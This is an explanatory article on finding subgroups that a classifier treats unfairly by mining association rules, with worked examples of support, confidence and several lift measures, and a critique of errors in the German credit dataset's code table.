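# Finding subgroups that a classifier treats unfairly with association rules, confidence and lift

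## What the method looks for, and the terms it uses

Association rule mining finds combinations of characteristics that often occur together in a set of records. Some auditors use it to look for small groups of people whom a classifier treats worse than others in a similar position. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, for example loan applicants into "high income" and "low income". *A Fair Selective Classifier to Put Humans in the Loop*, a 2024 workshop paper by Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, describes a classifier that predicts "low income" for 90% of the women aged 60 to 69 who work in sales, but for only 40% of the people of the same age and occupation who are not women.

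The classifier's task is to predict from a person's work, education and demographics whether he or she earns more than $50,000 a year. Lenders and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a bank that takes "high income" as a sign that an applicant can repay a loan. A plain comparison by sex would have raised some concern, since the classifier predicts a high income for 43% of white men and 17% of white women, a gap of 26 points. Among salespeople in their sixties the gap between women and everyone else is 50 points. The two comparisons do not cover quite the same people, but nobody could have guessed the second figure, or where to look for it, from the first. (The paper gives no head count for the older saleswomen, which matters for how far to trust the 90%.)

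In other data, a subgroup's high rate may barely change the average. Suppose that older saleswomen make up 2% of all women, and that the classifier predicts "low income" for 90% of them, 60% of other women and 60% of men. The rate for all women is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6%. An auditor who compares women with men finds a difference of 0.6 percentage points and passes the classifier.

Differences in how a classifier treats subgroups can also cancel out, so that they don't show when each attribute is checked alone. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example: a population divides evenly by race and by sex, and a classifier gives the good outcome only to Black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race get it, but no Black woman does. They found a less extreme case in real data on communities and crime. They trained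 a classifier to have nearly equal false positive rates (the share of truly negative cases labeled positive) across 36 groups, each defined by a single attribute. They then searched combinations of the same attributes and found a subgroup with a clearly different rate. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), standard methods for making classifiers fairer often satisfy the test for each single attribute but leave substantial violations for combinations.

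Combinations of attributes need checking too, but there are too many to check by hand. If there are ten attributes with five possible values each, a description of a group can fix each attribute at one value or leave it open. That gives six options per attribute and 6^10, or about 60 million, descriptions. Real data contain fewer, because many combinations match nobody, but the number is still large. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, searched 1,000 German credit records and found 6.6 million combinations that each matched at least ten people. On average, each person matched at least 66,000 of them. Ordinary statistical tests work well when an analyst already suspects that a particular group is treated unfairly, but Ruggieri and colleagues wanted to find the groups nobody suspects, such as older women who can hardly get a car loan from a lender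 whose overall figures for women look fine.

An auditor cannot count every set of people as a group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it misclassifies. Rule mining avoids this problem by considering only groups that a short list of attribute values can describe.

### The terms, on ten records

A **sensitive attribute** is a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, on which unequal treatment may be unlawful or unjust. The analyst decides which attributes count as sensitive, and the choice affects what the audit compares. In the opening example, Lenders and colleagues treated sex and race as sensitive and age as an ordinary attribute, so they compared older saleswomen with other older salespeople. In the German credit study, Ruggieri and colleagues treated being over 52 as sensitive, along with being a foreign worker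 and being a woman who is not single.

An **item** is one attribute with one value, such as sex = female. Numbers have to be grouped into bands first, so the example uses ages 60 to 69. An **itemset** is a combination of items. Ruggieri and colleagues insist on combinations because people may be prejudiced against a combination but not against any of its parts. They illustrate this with the superstition about a black cat crossing one's path, which doesn't apply to cats, black things or crossing paths in general.

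A **rule** has the form "sensitive itemset and context, therefore prediction", where the **context** is the non-sensitive part of the condition. In the opening example the rule is:

sex = female and (age = 60 to 69, occupation = sales), therefore low income

"Therefore" is a convention of the field and does not imply logical necessity or cause. A rule can hold for most or only a few of the people who match its condition, and the measures below show how many. Here are ten made-up records with a classifier's predictions.

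| Record | Sex | Age | Occupation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | female | 60–69 | sales | low income |
| 2 | female | 60–69 | sales | low income |
| 3 | female | 60–69 | sales | low income |
| 4 | female | 60–69 | sales | high income |
| 5 | female | 30–39 | management | high income |
| 6 | female | 40–49 | sales | high income |
| 7 | male | 60–69 | sales | low income |
| 8 | male | 60–69 | sales | high income |
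| 9 | male | 60–69 | sales | high income |
| 10 | male | 60–69 | farming | low income |

**Support** is the share of all records that match an itemset or a whole rule. Records 1 to 4 match the rule's condition, so the condition's support is 4/10 = 0.4. Three of those four also have the prediction "low income", so the whole rule's support is 3/10 = 0.3.

**Confidence** is the share of the people matching the condition who receive the rule's prediction. One gets it by dividing the second support by the first:

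confidence = support of the whole rule / support of its condition = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

The 90% in the opening example is a confidence in this sense. Machine learning also has an unrelated use of the word, for a classifier's estimate of how likely its prediction for a single case is to be correct.

**Lift** compares a rule's confidence with how common the prediction is among all records. Five of the ten people in the table have the prediction "low income", a share of 0.5, so:

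lift = confidence / share of all records with the prediction = 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5

Older saleswomen in the table get the prediction "low income" one and a half times as often as everyone in the table taken together. A lift of 1 means that the condition and the prediction are statistically independent. The shorter rule "sex = female, therefore low income" has a lift of 1, since three of the six women and two of the four men get that prediction, so someone who looked at sex alone would find no disparity.

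Ordinary lift is flawed for this purpose because it compares older saleswomen with everybody, including a manager in her thirties and a farmer. Part of the 1.5 may therefore come from being in one's sixties and working in sales. Four of the seven people in that context (57%) get "low income", compared with 50% overall. Extended lift and selection lift address this by comparing people only within the same context.

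### Direct and indirect discrimination

In law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on a forbidden ground such as sex or ethnicity. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, give the example of a restaurant that refuses to serve Roma people. Indirect discrimination comes from a requirement or practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at an unfair disadvantage. In the landmark American case Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma for unskilled work that did not require reading. The diploma requirement shut out most Black applicants.

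This distinction is simpler in rule mining. Discrimination is direct if the rule names a sensitive attribute, and indirect if it does not but burdens the same people. Ruggieri and colleagues give an example of the indirect kind, a rule that gives a bad credit rating to 95% of the people in one New York neighbourhood without mentioning race. If census data show that 80% of the residents are Black, then most of the people with bad ratings are Black, and the lender may be redlining, which means refusing credit by district and thereby by race.

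Deleting the sensitive column is therefore a poor safeguard. Hajian (2013) explains in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* that a classifier can infer ethnicity from the postal code. Deleting every column that correlates with ethnicity also removes much useful information.

The legal and technical meanings of "direct" can differ. A rule that names sex describes a pattern in the predictions, and an auditor can find such a rule even if the classifier never received sex as an input, as long as the auditor's own records include it. Such a rule cannot establish an intent to discriminate, which Romei and Ruggieri say a person alleging direct discrimination in court must demonstrate.

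### From credit decisions to classifiers

The method comes from Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, three computer scientists at the University of Pisa. Their 2008 paper, *Discrimination aware data mining*, introduced the idea of a discriminatory classification rule and tried it on the German credit data, in which each bank customer has a good or bad credit rating. Hajian credits the Pisa group with the first data mining approaches to discovering discrimination. Economists and statisticians had by then been measuring discrimination for about fifty years, mostly with regressions and comparisons of proportions. The Pisa group added an automatic search for the contexts in which to make such comparisons.

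Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini were first concerned with records of past decisions, such as a bank's decisions to grant or refuse credit. They already worried about classifiers too, because a program that learns from such records may turn old prejudices into general rules. A year later, their paper *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009) extended the method to classifiers that had learned from biased decisions and tested it on CPAR, a classifier made up of rules.

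Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, apply the same definitions to any classifier that outputs probabilities. They run the classifier on records not used in training and mine its predictions, as one step in building a classifier that can pass a case to a person instead of deciding it. Other recent work uses the mining step for related problems. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) adapts Apriori, the classic algorithm for finding frequent itemsets, to find parts of a population where two groups have markedly different outcomes. KM and Jain (2026), in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, use rules with high lift to describe the people whom PCA, a common method of compressing data, represents badly.

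An auditor can use the same formulas for a classifier's predictions as for human decisions. The last column of the table then holds what the classifier predicted instead of, for example, what a bank decided. A rule found in this table does not show whether the predictions were right. If the classifier predicts low incomes more often for older saleswomen than for their male colleagues, the women might really have low incomes more often.

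A flagged rule is a reason to investigate and does not prove unlawful discrimination. Ruggieri and colleagues write that a rule naming a protected group "does not necessarily provide evidence of discriminatory actions", and they measure how heavy a burden the rule describes before they call it discriminatory. Even the worst-looking rules are only prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that suffices unless the other side rebuts it. In the procedure described in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012), an analyst reviews the top-ranked rules by hand to judge whether they matter legally. The decision-maker may be able to justify the outcome. For example, a transport company that hires only people with a truck-driving licence will hire fewer women, but Romei and Ruggieri count the licence as a justified job requirement.

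For the older saleswomen, an investigator would want to know whether the men in the comparison work longer hours or have more education, and how often the classifier is wrong about each group. Among people with high incomes, the classifier wrongly predicts a low income for 57% of white women and 33% of white men. Those figures cover white women of all ages and occupations, so they are only indirect evidence of errors about the older saleswomen.

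## Mining rules from a classifier's predictions

An auditor runs the trained classifier on new records, replaces the true labels with its predictions, and searches the table for itemsets that occur often enough. Each frequent itemset that includes a prediction becomes a rule, and the auditor splits the rule's condition into a sensitive part and a context.

### Replacing the true answers with predictions

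The fresh records must not have been used in training. Lenders and colleagues train each classifier on 40% of their data, mine rules from another 15%, and use the rest for tuning and testing. This separation matters because some classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly. A random forest, one of the three types they test, combines the votes of many decision trees. With its usual settings, it returns nearly every label it was trained on, so an auditor who mined those predictions would mostly be studying the training data itself. On new records from the income task, its predictions match people's recorded incomes only 78% of the time.

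The ten-record table above already has predictions in its last column. Suppose that the classifier is wrong about the women in records 2 and 3, who really have high incomes, and right about everyone else. The rule for older saleswomen has a confidence of 75% in the predictions but only 25% in the true incomes. The 75% is a fact about the classifier, whether or not its predictions are correct. (Some other pattern miners search a column of the classifier's errors instead, which requires the true answers.)

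An auditor who mines predictions doesn't need the true answers. A bank could audit its classifier on this month's applicants before anyone knows who will repay. In *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009), an automatic system decides a pool of cases, and a program extracts rules from those decisions. The choice of pool affects the result because a group missing from the pool cannot appear in any rule, and a rule's confidence is an average over whichever members of the group are in the pool.

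The test on CPAR, also from 2009, was an early application to a trained classifier. CPAR (Classification based on Predictive Association Rules) learns if-then rules from training data and classifies a new case by comparing the accuracy of the best matching rules for each class. For rule-based classifiers, Pedreschi and colleagues also proposed correcting the confidence of the discriminatory rules. This repair is not possible for a random forest or a neural network, because the mined rules only describe the model's predictions and the model contains no matching rule to adjust.

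### Cutting numbers into bands

*Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, lists the need to group numbers into bands as one of the method's technical limitations. This need applies to attributes such as age and income and to decisions such as a wage or a loan rate. Only the auditor's copy of the data needs bands, so the classifier can still use exact ages. But a band may include people whom the classifier treats quite differently.

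Here are made-up predictions for 120 salespeople.

| Age | Women predicted "low income" | Others predicted "low income" |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 60–64 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 65–69 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

With five-year age bands, the gap for women aged 60 to 64 is 50 points. Widening the band to 60 to 69 halves the gap, with rates of 70% for women and 45% for the others, and a single band from 55 to 69 reduces it to 17 points. Lenders and colleagues keep only rules with a confidence of at least 85%, so an auditor using their threshold would find the subgroup with five-year bands but miss it with either of the wider ones. An auditor could also miss it with very narrow bands, because a one-year band might contain only four women and the rule could fall below the minimum support.

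A wide age band can also make a classifier appear to treat a subgroup differently when it does not. Suppose the classifier predicts "low income" for 20% of salespeople in their fifties and 80% of those in their sixties, regardless of sex. Suppose also that 40 of the 50 women are in their sixties, but only 10 of the 50 men are. In a band from 50 to 69, the rate is 68% for women and 32% for men. This 36-point gap comes entirely from age and disappears if the auditor splits the band at 60.

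A program seems to have set the bands in the German credit study. The age limits in its rules, 30.2, 41.4 and 52.6 years, are equally spaced, and one rule applies to people with "1.6 to 2.2" existing credits, which can only mean two. The choice of limits can greatly affect a rule's confidence when few people match the rule. Ruggieri and colleagues report a rule about people with large savings who had been in their jobs for one to four years. Only 2 of the 18 people in this group had bad credit. They were also the only two over 52.6, so the rule "over 52.6, therefore bad credit" has a confidence of 100% in this group. If the limit had been a few years lower and had included two more people, both with good credit, the confidence would have been 50%.

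The predicted outcome may also be a band, such as "high income" in the income task, where the cut-off is $50,000. An older census dataset called Adult uses the same cut-off, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, warns that a model's measured accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to it.

### Marking the sensitive items

Before the search, the auditor lists the sensitive itemsets. In the German credit study, the list included the older people, foreign workers and non-single women mentioned above, as well as unskilled or unemployed non-residents. Ruggieri and colleagues require that if two itemsets are on the list, their combination is on it too.

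Without that requirement, some conditions could split into a sensitive part and a context in more than one way. Suppose "female" and "60 to 69" are each on the list but their combination is not. The condition "female, 60 to 69, sales" could then mean women among salespeople in their sixties, or people in their sixties among saleswomen, and the auditor would use a different comparison group for each. If the combination is also on the list, the sensitive part is always the largest sensitive itemset in the condition, here "female, 60 to 69", and the context is "sales". If only "female" is on the list, the context is "60 to 69, sales", as in the opening example.

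### How Apriori finds the frequent itemsets

An itemset is frequent if its support reaches a minimum the auditor chooses. In 1994, Agrawal and Srikant published the Apriori algorithm for finding frequent itemsets. It relies on the fact that an itemset can't have higher support than any of its parts. Everyone who matches "female, 60 to 69, sales" also matches "female, sales", so if too few people match the shorter itemset, too few match the longer one. Apriori starts with single items, moves on to longer itemsets, and skips any that contain a part it has already found to be too rare.

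With the ten records and a minimum support of 0.3, which is three records, the search goes as follows.

1. **Single items.** There are ten. Six of them are frequent: female (6 records), male (4), 60 to 69 (8), sales (8), low income (5) and high income (5). The other four, such as farming, occur once each, and Apriori drops them.
2. **Pairs.** The six remaining items form 13 pairs that a single record could match. Apriori counts all 13 and drops two, "male, low income" and "male, high income", which occur twice each.
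3. **Triples.** Twelve are possible with the remaining items. Four contain a dropped pair, such as "male, sales, low income", so Apriori skips them. It counts the other eight and keeps six.
4. **Sets of four.** Four are possible, but three contain a part that was too rare. The fourth is "female, 60 to 69, sales, low income". It matches records 1, 2 and 3, so it is frequent.

Apriori counted 32 of the 143 itemsets that a record with these attributes could match here. Skipping the others doesn't affect accuracy, since they would all have fallen below the minimum support. But a subgroup below that minimum never appears in the output, however badly the classifier treats it, so the minimum (discussed below with the other thresholds) limits what an audit can find.

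### From itemsets to rules

In general association rule mining, an itemset of four items can produce 14 rules, one for each way of splitting the items into a condition and a conclusion. An audit needs only the rule whose conclusion is the prediction. For each frequent itemset that contains a prediction, the program of Ruggieri and colleagues removes the prediction, looks up the support of the remaining items, and divides the support of the full itemset by it to get the confidence. The lookup always succeeds because any part of a frequent itemset is also frequent.

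The program then splits each rule's condition and stores the rules with a sensitive part separately from those without one. The auditor still needs the rules without a sensitive part because they supply the figures for comparison, such as the 57% for all the older salespeople in the example.

Apriori never counted the older salesmen with a predicted low income because it had already dropped "male, low income", but the auditor can work out the men's rate by subtraction. The context has seven people, four of them women, so three are men. Four people in the context have the prediction "low income", three of them women, so one is a man. The men's rate is therefore 1/3. The four counts used here (7, 4, 4 and 3) are for the frequent itemset or parts of it, so the auditor can do the same calculation for every rule the search returns, as long as the search covered all the records together.

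### Mining each demographic group separately

Lenders and colleagues run Apriori separately on the records for each value of a sensitive attribute and for each combination of values. Their income data has two sexes and three categories of race, which makes 11 runs: two for the sexes, three for the races and six for the combinations.

The reason for mining each group separately is that a single minimum support favours large groups. For example, 10,000 records might include 4,500 white men and 200 Black women. If the minimum is 1% of all records, a pattern must cover at least 100 people, which is half of the Black women but only about 2% of the white men. Most of the remaining rules would be about white men, and an auditor might conclude that there is nothing unusual about how the classifier treats Black women. When each group is mined separately, the minimum is 1% of that group, which is 45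 white men or 2 Black women.

Two people are very weak evidence. Lenders and colleagues then test each rule for statistical significance, so the separate runs determine which rules are tested. Separate runs also make the subtraction shortcut impossible, since a run on women's records contains no men. The auditor has to use the full set of records to count the people in the same context who are outside the group.

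For a favourable prediction like "high income", they instead keep only rules about the reference group, such as white men, to show whom the classifier favours.

### The German credit data and its coding errors

The number of rules grows quickly as the minimum support falls. The table gives the counts that Ruggieri and colleagues obtained from the 1,000 German credit records. They mined the credit labels in the data rather than a classifier's predictions, but predictions for the same people could yield a similar number of rules.

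| Minimum support | People needed | Frequent itemsets | Rules with a sensitive part | Rules without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6.6 million | 1.45 million | 1.27 million |
| 0.5% | 5 | 26.8 million | 6.4 million | 5.3 million |
| 0.3% | 3 | 79.0 million | 20.0 million | 15.9 million |

At the lowest setting there are 20,000 rules with a sensitive part for every person in the data. Nobody can read 20 million rules, and many of them describe nearly the same people in different words. Computing time was not the obstacle, because once the 79 million frequent itemsets were ready, a desktop computer of the time took less than nine minutes to turn them into rules and under three more to compare the rules.

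The descriptions are unreliable because researchers used these data for decades with a faulty code table, the list of what each code number stands for. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction based on German-language sources. The corrected release, *South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019), describes the errors in the old version as severe.

The correction removes the basis for any finding about sex. One attribute combines sex with marital status, and it gives single men the same code as women who are not single. The old table listed that code as women only. Ruggieri and colleagues report that senior non-single women who wanted to buy a used car all had bad credit, but the three people the rule covers may include single men. Ruggieri and colleagues also searched for favoured groups and concluded that single men, people in their forties or both had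 an advantage. The customers they took for single men had a different code from the real single men, so they cannot have been single men.

The old table reversed the two values of the foreign-worker attribute, so it listed more than 95% of the bank's customers as foreign workers. Fewer than 5% actually were, which is fewer than 50 people. Ruggieri and colleagues marked "foreign worker = yes" as sensitive, so they unknowingly treated the German majority as a protected group.

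This probably inflated their rule counts. If a rule matches 20 people, adding an item that more than 95% of all customers have removes less than one person on average. Most rules without a sensitive part would therefore have a near-copy that includes "foreign worker = yes" and counts as a rule about a protected group. A large share of the 1.45 million rules in the table may be such copies. The number of frequent itemsets is unaffected, because it does not depend on what the codes mean.

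*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that the reversed values do not affect purely numerical results, since a classifier performs the same whatever its inputs are called. But they mislead anyone who explores the data or tries to explain a result in words. An auditor who mines rules does both, so a wrong code table affects rule mining more than it affects a comparison of accuracy scores.

Everyone in the data had received a loan, between 1973 and 1975, and the "bad credit" label records whether the person kept to the contract. The rules therefore describe who failed to repay. Ruggieri and colleagues instead read the label as a rating that someone had assigned, and so as a decision that could be discriminatory. A bank that demanded more of women than of men might even see fewer defaults among the women it accepted. Whoever assembled the data also heavily oversampled bad loans, so the 30% share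 of bad credit, and every confidence calculated from it, is higher than it was among the bank's actual borrowers.

Researchers have continued to infer sex from the old codes. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women and 690 men, of whom 109 and 191 defaulted, giving default rates of 35% and 28%. However, the group counted as women includes an unknown number of single men. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still derives a binary gender attribute from the old categories, more than six years after the correction.

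## How the lift measures compare two groups

Ordinary lift compares a group with everyone in the data. The measures that replace it compare the group only with people in the same context, and nearly all of them use the same four counts. Suppose 200 salespeople in their sixties apply to the bank in the opening example, which refuses anyone for whom the classifier predicts "low income". The refusal rates, 90% for the women and 40% for everyone else, come from the opening example, but the head counts are made up.

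| | Denied | Granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group (women) | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Everyone else in the context | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Whole context | 105 | 95 | 200 |

The table gives three denial rates:

- p1 = 45/50 = 0.90 for the protected group
- p2 = 60/150 = 0.40 for the **complement group**, meaning everyone in the context who is outside the protected group (many papers call them "unprotected")
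- p = 105/200 = 0.525 for the whole context

Each rate is also the confidence of a rule. The rule about older saleswomen has confidence p1, and the same rule about people in that context who are not women has confidence p2. A third rule has only the context as its condition. Ruggieri and colleagues call it the base rule, and its confidence is p.

### Selection lift, the granting ratio and odds lift

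**Selection lift** compares p1 with p2, either as a difference (0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50) or as a ratio (0.90/0.40 = 2.25). Statisticians call these the risk difference and the risk ratio. According to Romei and Ruggieri, the names come mainly from medical statistics, where researchers compare, for example, how often two groups of patients fall ill.

The difference, multiplied by the number of women, gives the number of extra refusals. If the bank had refused women at the same rate as everyone else, it would have refused 20 of them instead of 45, so the gap of 0.50 amounts to 25 women. The ratio of 2.25 doesn't give this number, since it would be the same if the rates were 9% and 4%.

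An auditor can also compare how often the two groups get the loan. The **granting ratio** is (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) = 0.10/0.60 = 0.17, and values below 1 here indicate a disadvantage. In the same 200 decisions, the bank refuses women a little over twice as often as other applicants and grants them loans a sixth as often. The disparity therefore looks larger or smaller depending on which outcome the ratio compares, while the difference is 50 percentage points for both refusals and loans.

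**Odds lift** compares odds instead of rates. The odds of refusal are 45 to 5, or 9, for the women and 60 to 90, or 0.67, for the others, so the odds lift is 13.5. This equals the ratio of denial rates (2.25) divided by the ratio of granting rates (0.167). The bank refuses women 2.25 times as often as the others, but the odds lift is easily misread as meaning 13.5 times as often. The misreading matters little when refusals are rare, because the two ratios are then close. With denial rates of 9% and 4%, the odds lift is 2.37 and the ratio of the rates is 2.25.

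Authors use "slift", the usual abbreviation of selection lift, for different measures. Hajian uses it for the ratio of denial rates and adds a subscript for the difference. Lenders and colleagues use it for the difference. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) uses it for the ratio of granting rates. A reported slift of 0.5 could therefore mean that the protected group's denial rate is 50 percentage points higher than the others', that its denial rate is half theirs, or that its granting rate is half theirs. In the second case, the protected group is better off than the others.

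### Contrasted lift

If a sensitive attribute has more than two values, the complement group combines several groups. **Contrasted lift**, as Hajian defines it, compares the protected group with the value of the same attribute that has the lowest denial rate. Suppose that the 50 protected applicants belong to one ethnic group and the other 150 belong to two others, one of 100 people and one of 50. The bank refuses 50 applicants in the group of 100 and 10 in the group of 50. Selection lift is still 2.25, because the bank refuses 60 of the 150 overall, but contrasted lift is 0.90/0.20 = 4.5.

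The lowest rate has to be above zero because the measure divides by it. This excludes any group that the bank never refuses, even though no group could be more favoured. Very small groups can also distort the result. If ten of the 150 people formed a separate ethnic group and the bank refused one of them, contrasted lift would be 0.90/0.10 = 9, a figure that depends on a single refusal.

### Extended lift depends on the size of the group

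**Extended lift** divides the rule's confidence by the confidence of the base rule, which gives p1/p = 0.90/0.525 = 1.71 in the example. Ruggieri and colleagues show that it is ordinary lift calculated only among the people in the context. They also show that an auditor can get the same number from the make-up of the refused applicants. Women are 43% of the people refused (45 of 105) and 25% of all applicants (50 of 200), and the ratio of these shares is also 1.71. This version corresponds to a principle in discrimination law, under which a group's over-representation among those refused is a sign of disadvantage.

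The whole context includes the protected group, so extended lift partly compares the group with itself. If w is the group's share of the context and r is the ratio p1/p2, then

p = w × p1 + (1 − w) × p2

extended lift = p1/p = r / (1 + w × (r − 1))

As the protected group's share grows, p gets closer to p1 and extended lift gets closer to 1. In the next table, the bank refuses 90% of the protected group and 40% of the others, and only the group's share changes.

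| Protected group's share of the context | Denial rate in the whole context | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5% | 2.12 |
| 25% | 52.5% | 1.71 |
| 50% | 65.0% | 1.38 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 1.16 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 1.03 |

In the ten-record table used earlier, the rates are 75% for the older saleswomen and 33% for the older salesmen, which gives the same ratio as at the bank, 2.25. But women make up more than half of that context, so their extended lift is only 1.31.

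Extended lift also has an upper limit that depends on the group's share. Since p is at least w × p1, extended lift cannot exceed 1/w. For a group that makes up 75% of its context, the limit is 1.33, and the rule reaches it only if everyone the bank refuses belongs to the group. With the cut-off of 3 that Ruggieri and colleagues use in some of their examples, an auditor could never flag a group that makes up more than a third of its context, however badly the bank treated it.

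This limit also reduces the effect of the reversed foreign-worker code in the German credit data. If the data list 95% of the customers in a context as foreign workers, a rule whose only sensitive item is "foreign worker = yes" has an extended lift of at most 1.05, so few such rules could have reached a cut-off of 3.

A rule's confidence cannot exceed 1, so its extended lift cannot exceed 1/p, where p is the base confidence. If p is 0.525, the limit is 1.90. The rule about the two customers over 52.6, the only two of 18 with bad credit, has a base confidence of 2/18 and reaches its limit of 9. None of the other 16 customers had bad credit, so p2 is 0, and selection lift as a ratio and odds lift are both undefined. Selection lift as a difference is 1.00, its highest possible value. A program that ranks rules by either of the undefined ratios must handle these cases separately, or it may drop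 the rules with the greatest contrast.

Ruggieri and colleagues report another rule with 100% confidence, about people older than 52.6 with two existing credits who had been in their jobs for one to four years. It covers five people, compared with two for the previous rule, but its extended lift is only 3.60 because bad credit was more common in that context (28% compared with 11%). When several rules have a confidence of 100%, their order by extended lift depends only on how rare the outcome is in each context. An auditor can limit this effect by requiring a minimum confidence for the base rule. For instance, a minimum of 20% caps extended lift at 5. Ruggieri and colleagues found that raising the minimum reduced both the number of rules above a given cut-off and the highest lift.

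### Checking the good outcome and the bad one together

A small relative drop in a common good outcome can correspond to a large relative rise in a rare bad one. Ruggieri and colleagues found an example among customers who wanted to buy a used car and had no checking account. In this context, 96.3% of all customers had good credit, compared with 84.6% of those recorded as women who were not single. The extended lift for good credit is 0.846/0.963 = 0.88, which looks like a minor disadvantage. But 3.7% of all customers in the context had bad credit, compared with 15.4% of these women, and the extended lift for bad credit is 4.15.

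To catch such cases, Ruggieri and colleagues define a stronger measure called **glift**. It applies when there are only two possible outcomes. For a rule with confidence γ (gamma) and a base rule with confidence δ (delta),

glift = γ/δ if γ is at least δ, and (1 − γ)/(1 − δ) otherwise

Glift is the larger of the extended lifts for the two outcomes. In the used-car example, the rules for good and bad credit therefore both have a glift of 4.15, so an auditor who mined only one of them would still see the high value.

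A search may return only one of the two rules. With a minimum support of 1%, it finds the rule for good credit, which matches 11 of the 1,000 records (1.1%), but drops the rule for bad credit, which matches two. At that minimum support, most of the rules in the German credit data that exceeded a cut-off on glift were rules for good credit that revealed a disadvantage in bad credit.

The drawback is that glift can be high on very little evidence. The group in the used-car example has only 13 members, two of whom had bad credit. Some of the 13 may be single men, because the code table was faulty. A minimum support of ten people would normally prevent a finding based on two people, but it doesn't with glift.

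Glift also does not show which group is worse off, because it is never below 1. At the bank, where women are a quarter of the applicants and most of the women are refused, glift is 1.71. Suppose instead that the bank refused 10% of the women and 47.5% of all applicants. Glift would again be 1.71 (0.90/0.525), although the women would be much better off than the other applicants. An auditor who uses glift therefore has to check the refusal rates to see which group is worse off.

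### Why the choice of measure changes the list of worst rules

The table lists the measures that use p1, p2 and p, with their values for the 200 applicants. The last two are variants of extended lift.

| Measure | Formula | Value | Value if the rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection lift, difference | p1 − p2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Selection lift, ratio | p1/p2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Granting ratio | (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) | 0.17 | 1 |
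| Odds lift | p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)) | 13.5 | 1 |
| Extended lift | p1/p | 1.71 | 1 |
| Extended difference | p1 − p | 0.375 | 0 |
| Extended granting ratio | (1 − p1)/(1 − p) | 0.21 | 1 |

All seven measures give the same answer on whether the protected group is at a disadvantage. The overall rate p is a weighted average of p1 and p2, so it lies between them, and p1 is higher than p whenever p1 is higher than p2. If the protected group has the higher denial rate, its granting rate is lower and its odds of denial are higher.

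An analyst has time to review only the worst rules by hand. In their 2012 study of top-ranked rules, Pedreschi and colleagues tested whether the measures also agree on which rules those are. They mined the German credit data with a minimum support of 2%, or 20 people, ranked the rules by each measure and compared the top 1,000. In the ranking by risk ratio (selection lift as a ratio), the first rule had a value of 9.52 and the thousandth 2.10. The next table compares that list with the top 1,000 under other measures.

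| Measure used for the ranking | Highest risk ratio left out of the top 1,000 | Lowest risk ratio let in |
|---|---|---|
| Odds lift | 2.48 | 1.52 |
| Selection lift, difference | 6.26 | 1.40 |
| Granting ratio | 7.77 | 1.24 |
| Extended lift | 9.52 | 1.31 |

Odds lift is a fairly good substitute for the risk ratio. The rules it leaves out are close to the bottom of the risk-ratio list, because the two measures nearly coincide when denial rates are low. Difference is a worse substitute, since its top 1,000 leaves out a rule with a risk ratio of 6.26. That rule's difference must be below about 0.20, the value of the thousandth rule in the ranking by difference, so its denial rates are at most 24% for the protected group and 4% for the others. Its difference is small because more than three quarters of the protected group had good credit.

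Ranking by risk ratio also leaves out rules, some with differences in denial rates as high as 0.36. A rule with that difference and a risk ratio below 2.10 must have denial rates of at least 69% and 33%. An auditor who ranked by risk ratio would miss such a group, even though more than two thirds of its members were denied.

The rule with the highest risk ratio in the study, 9.52, was not among the top 1,000 rules by extended lift, so its extended lift was below 1.23. By the formula above, this is possible only if the protected group makes up about 79% or more of the rule's context. In the German data, women and older people rarely form such a large majority of any context, but people recorded as foreign workers usually do. The rule may well be about "foreign worker = yes", and so really about the German majority.

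The lists differed most when the measures used different comparison groups. Rankings that compared the protected group with the complement group shared few rules with the matching rankings that used the whole context. Among the measures that use only p1 and p2, the risk ratio and the granting ratio shared the fewest rules. Pedreschi and colleagues consider this pair important in practice, since the EU Court of Justice has emphasised the risk ratio and American courts mainly use the granting ratio. (Their conclusion accidentally swaps the two jurisdictions.)

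Two measures could also rank their shared rules differently. Pedreschi and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau stayed mostly above 0.5 for the risk ratio and odds lift, but it was unstable for the other pairs. So reading further down one list is not a reliable way to find the worst rules on another.

Lowering the minimum support made the lists differ more. At 2%, the extended difference and the extended granting ratio produced almost the same top rules. At 0.5%, an analyst had to take at least the top 500 rules from each list before half of them matched. The Adult census data showed the same trend. There, 2% of the records is 976 people, and most small groups of interest would require a much lower minimum. The choice of measure therefore matters more to someone looking for small subgroups.

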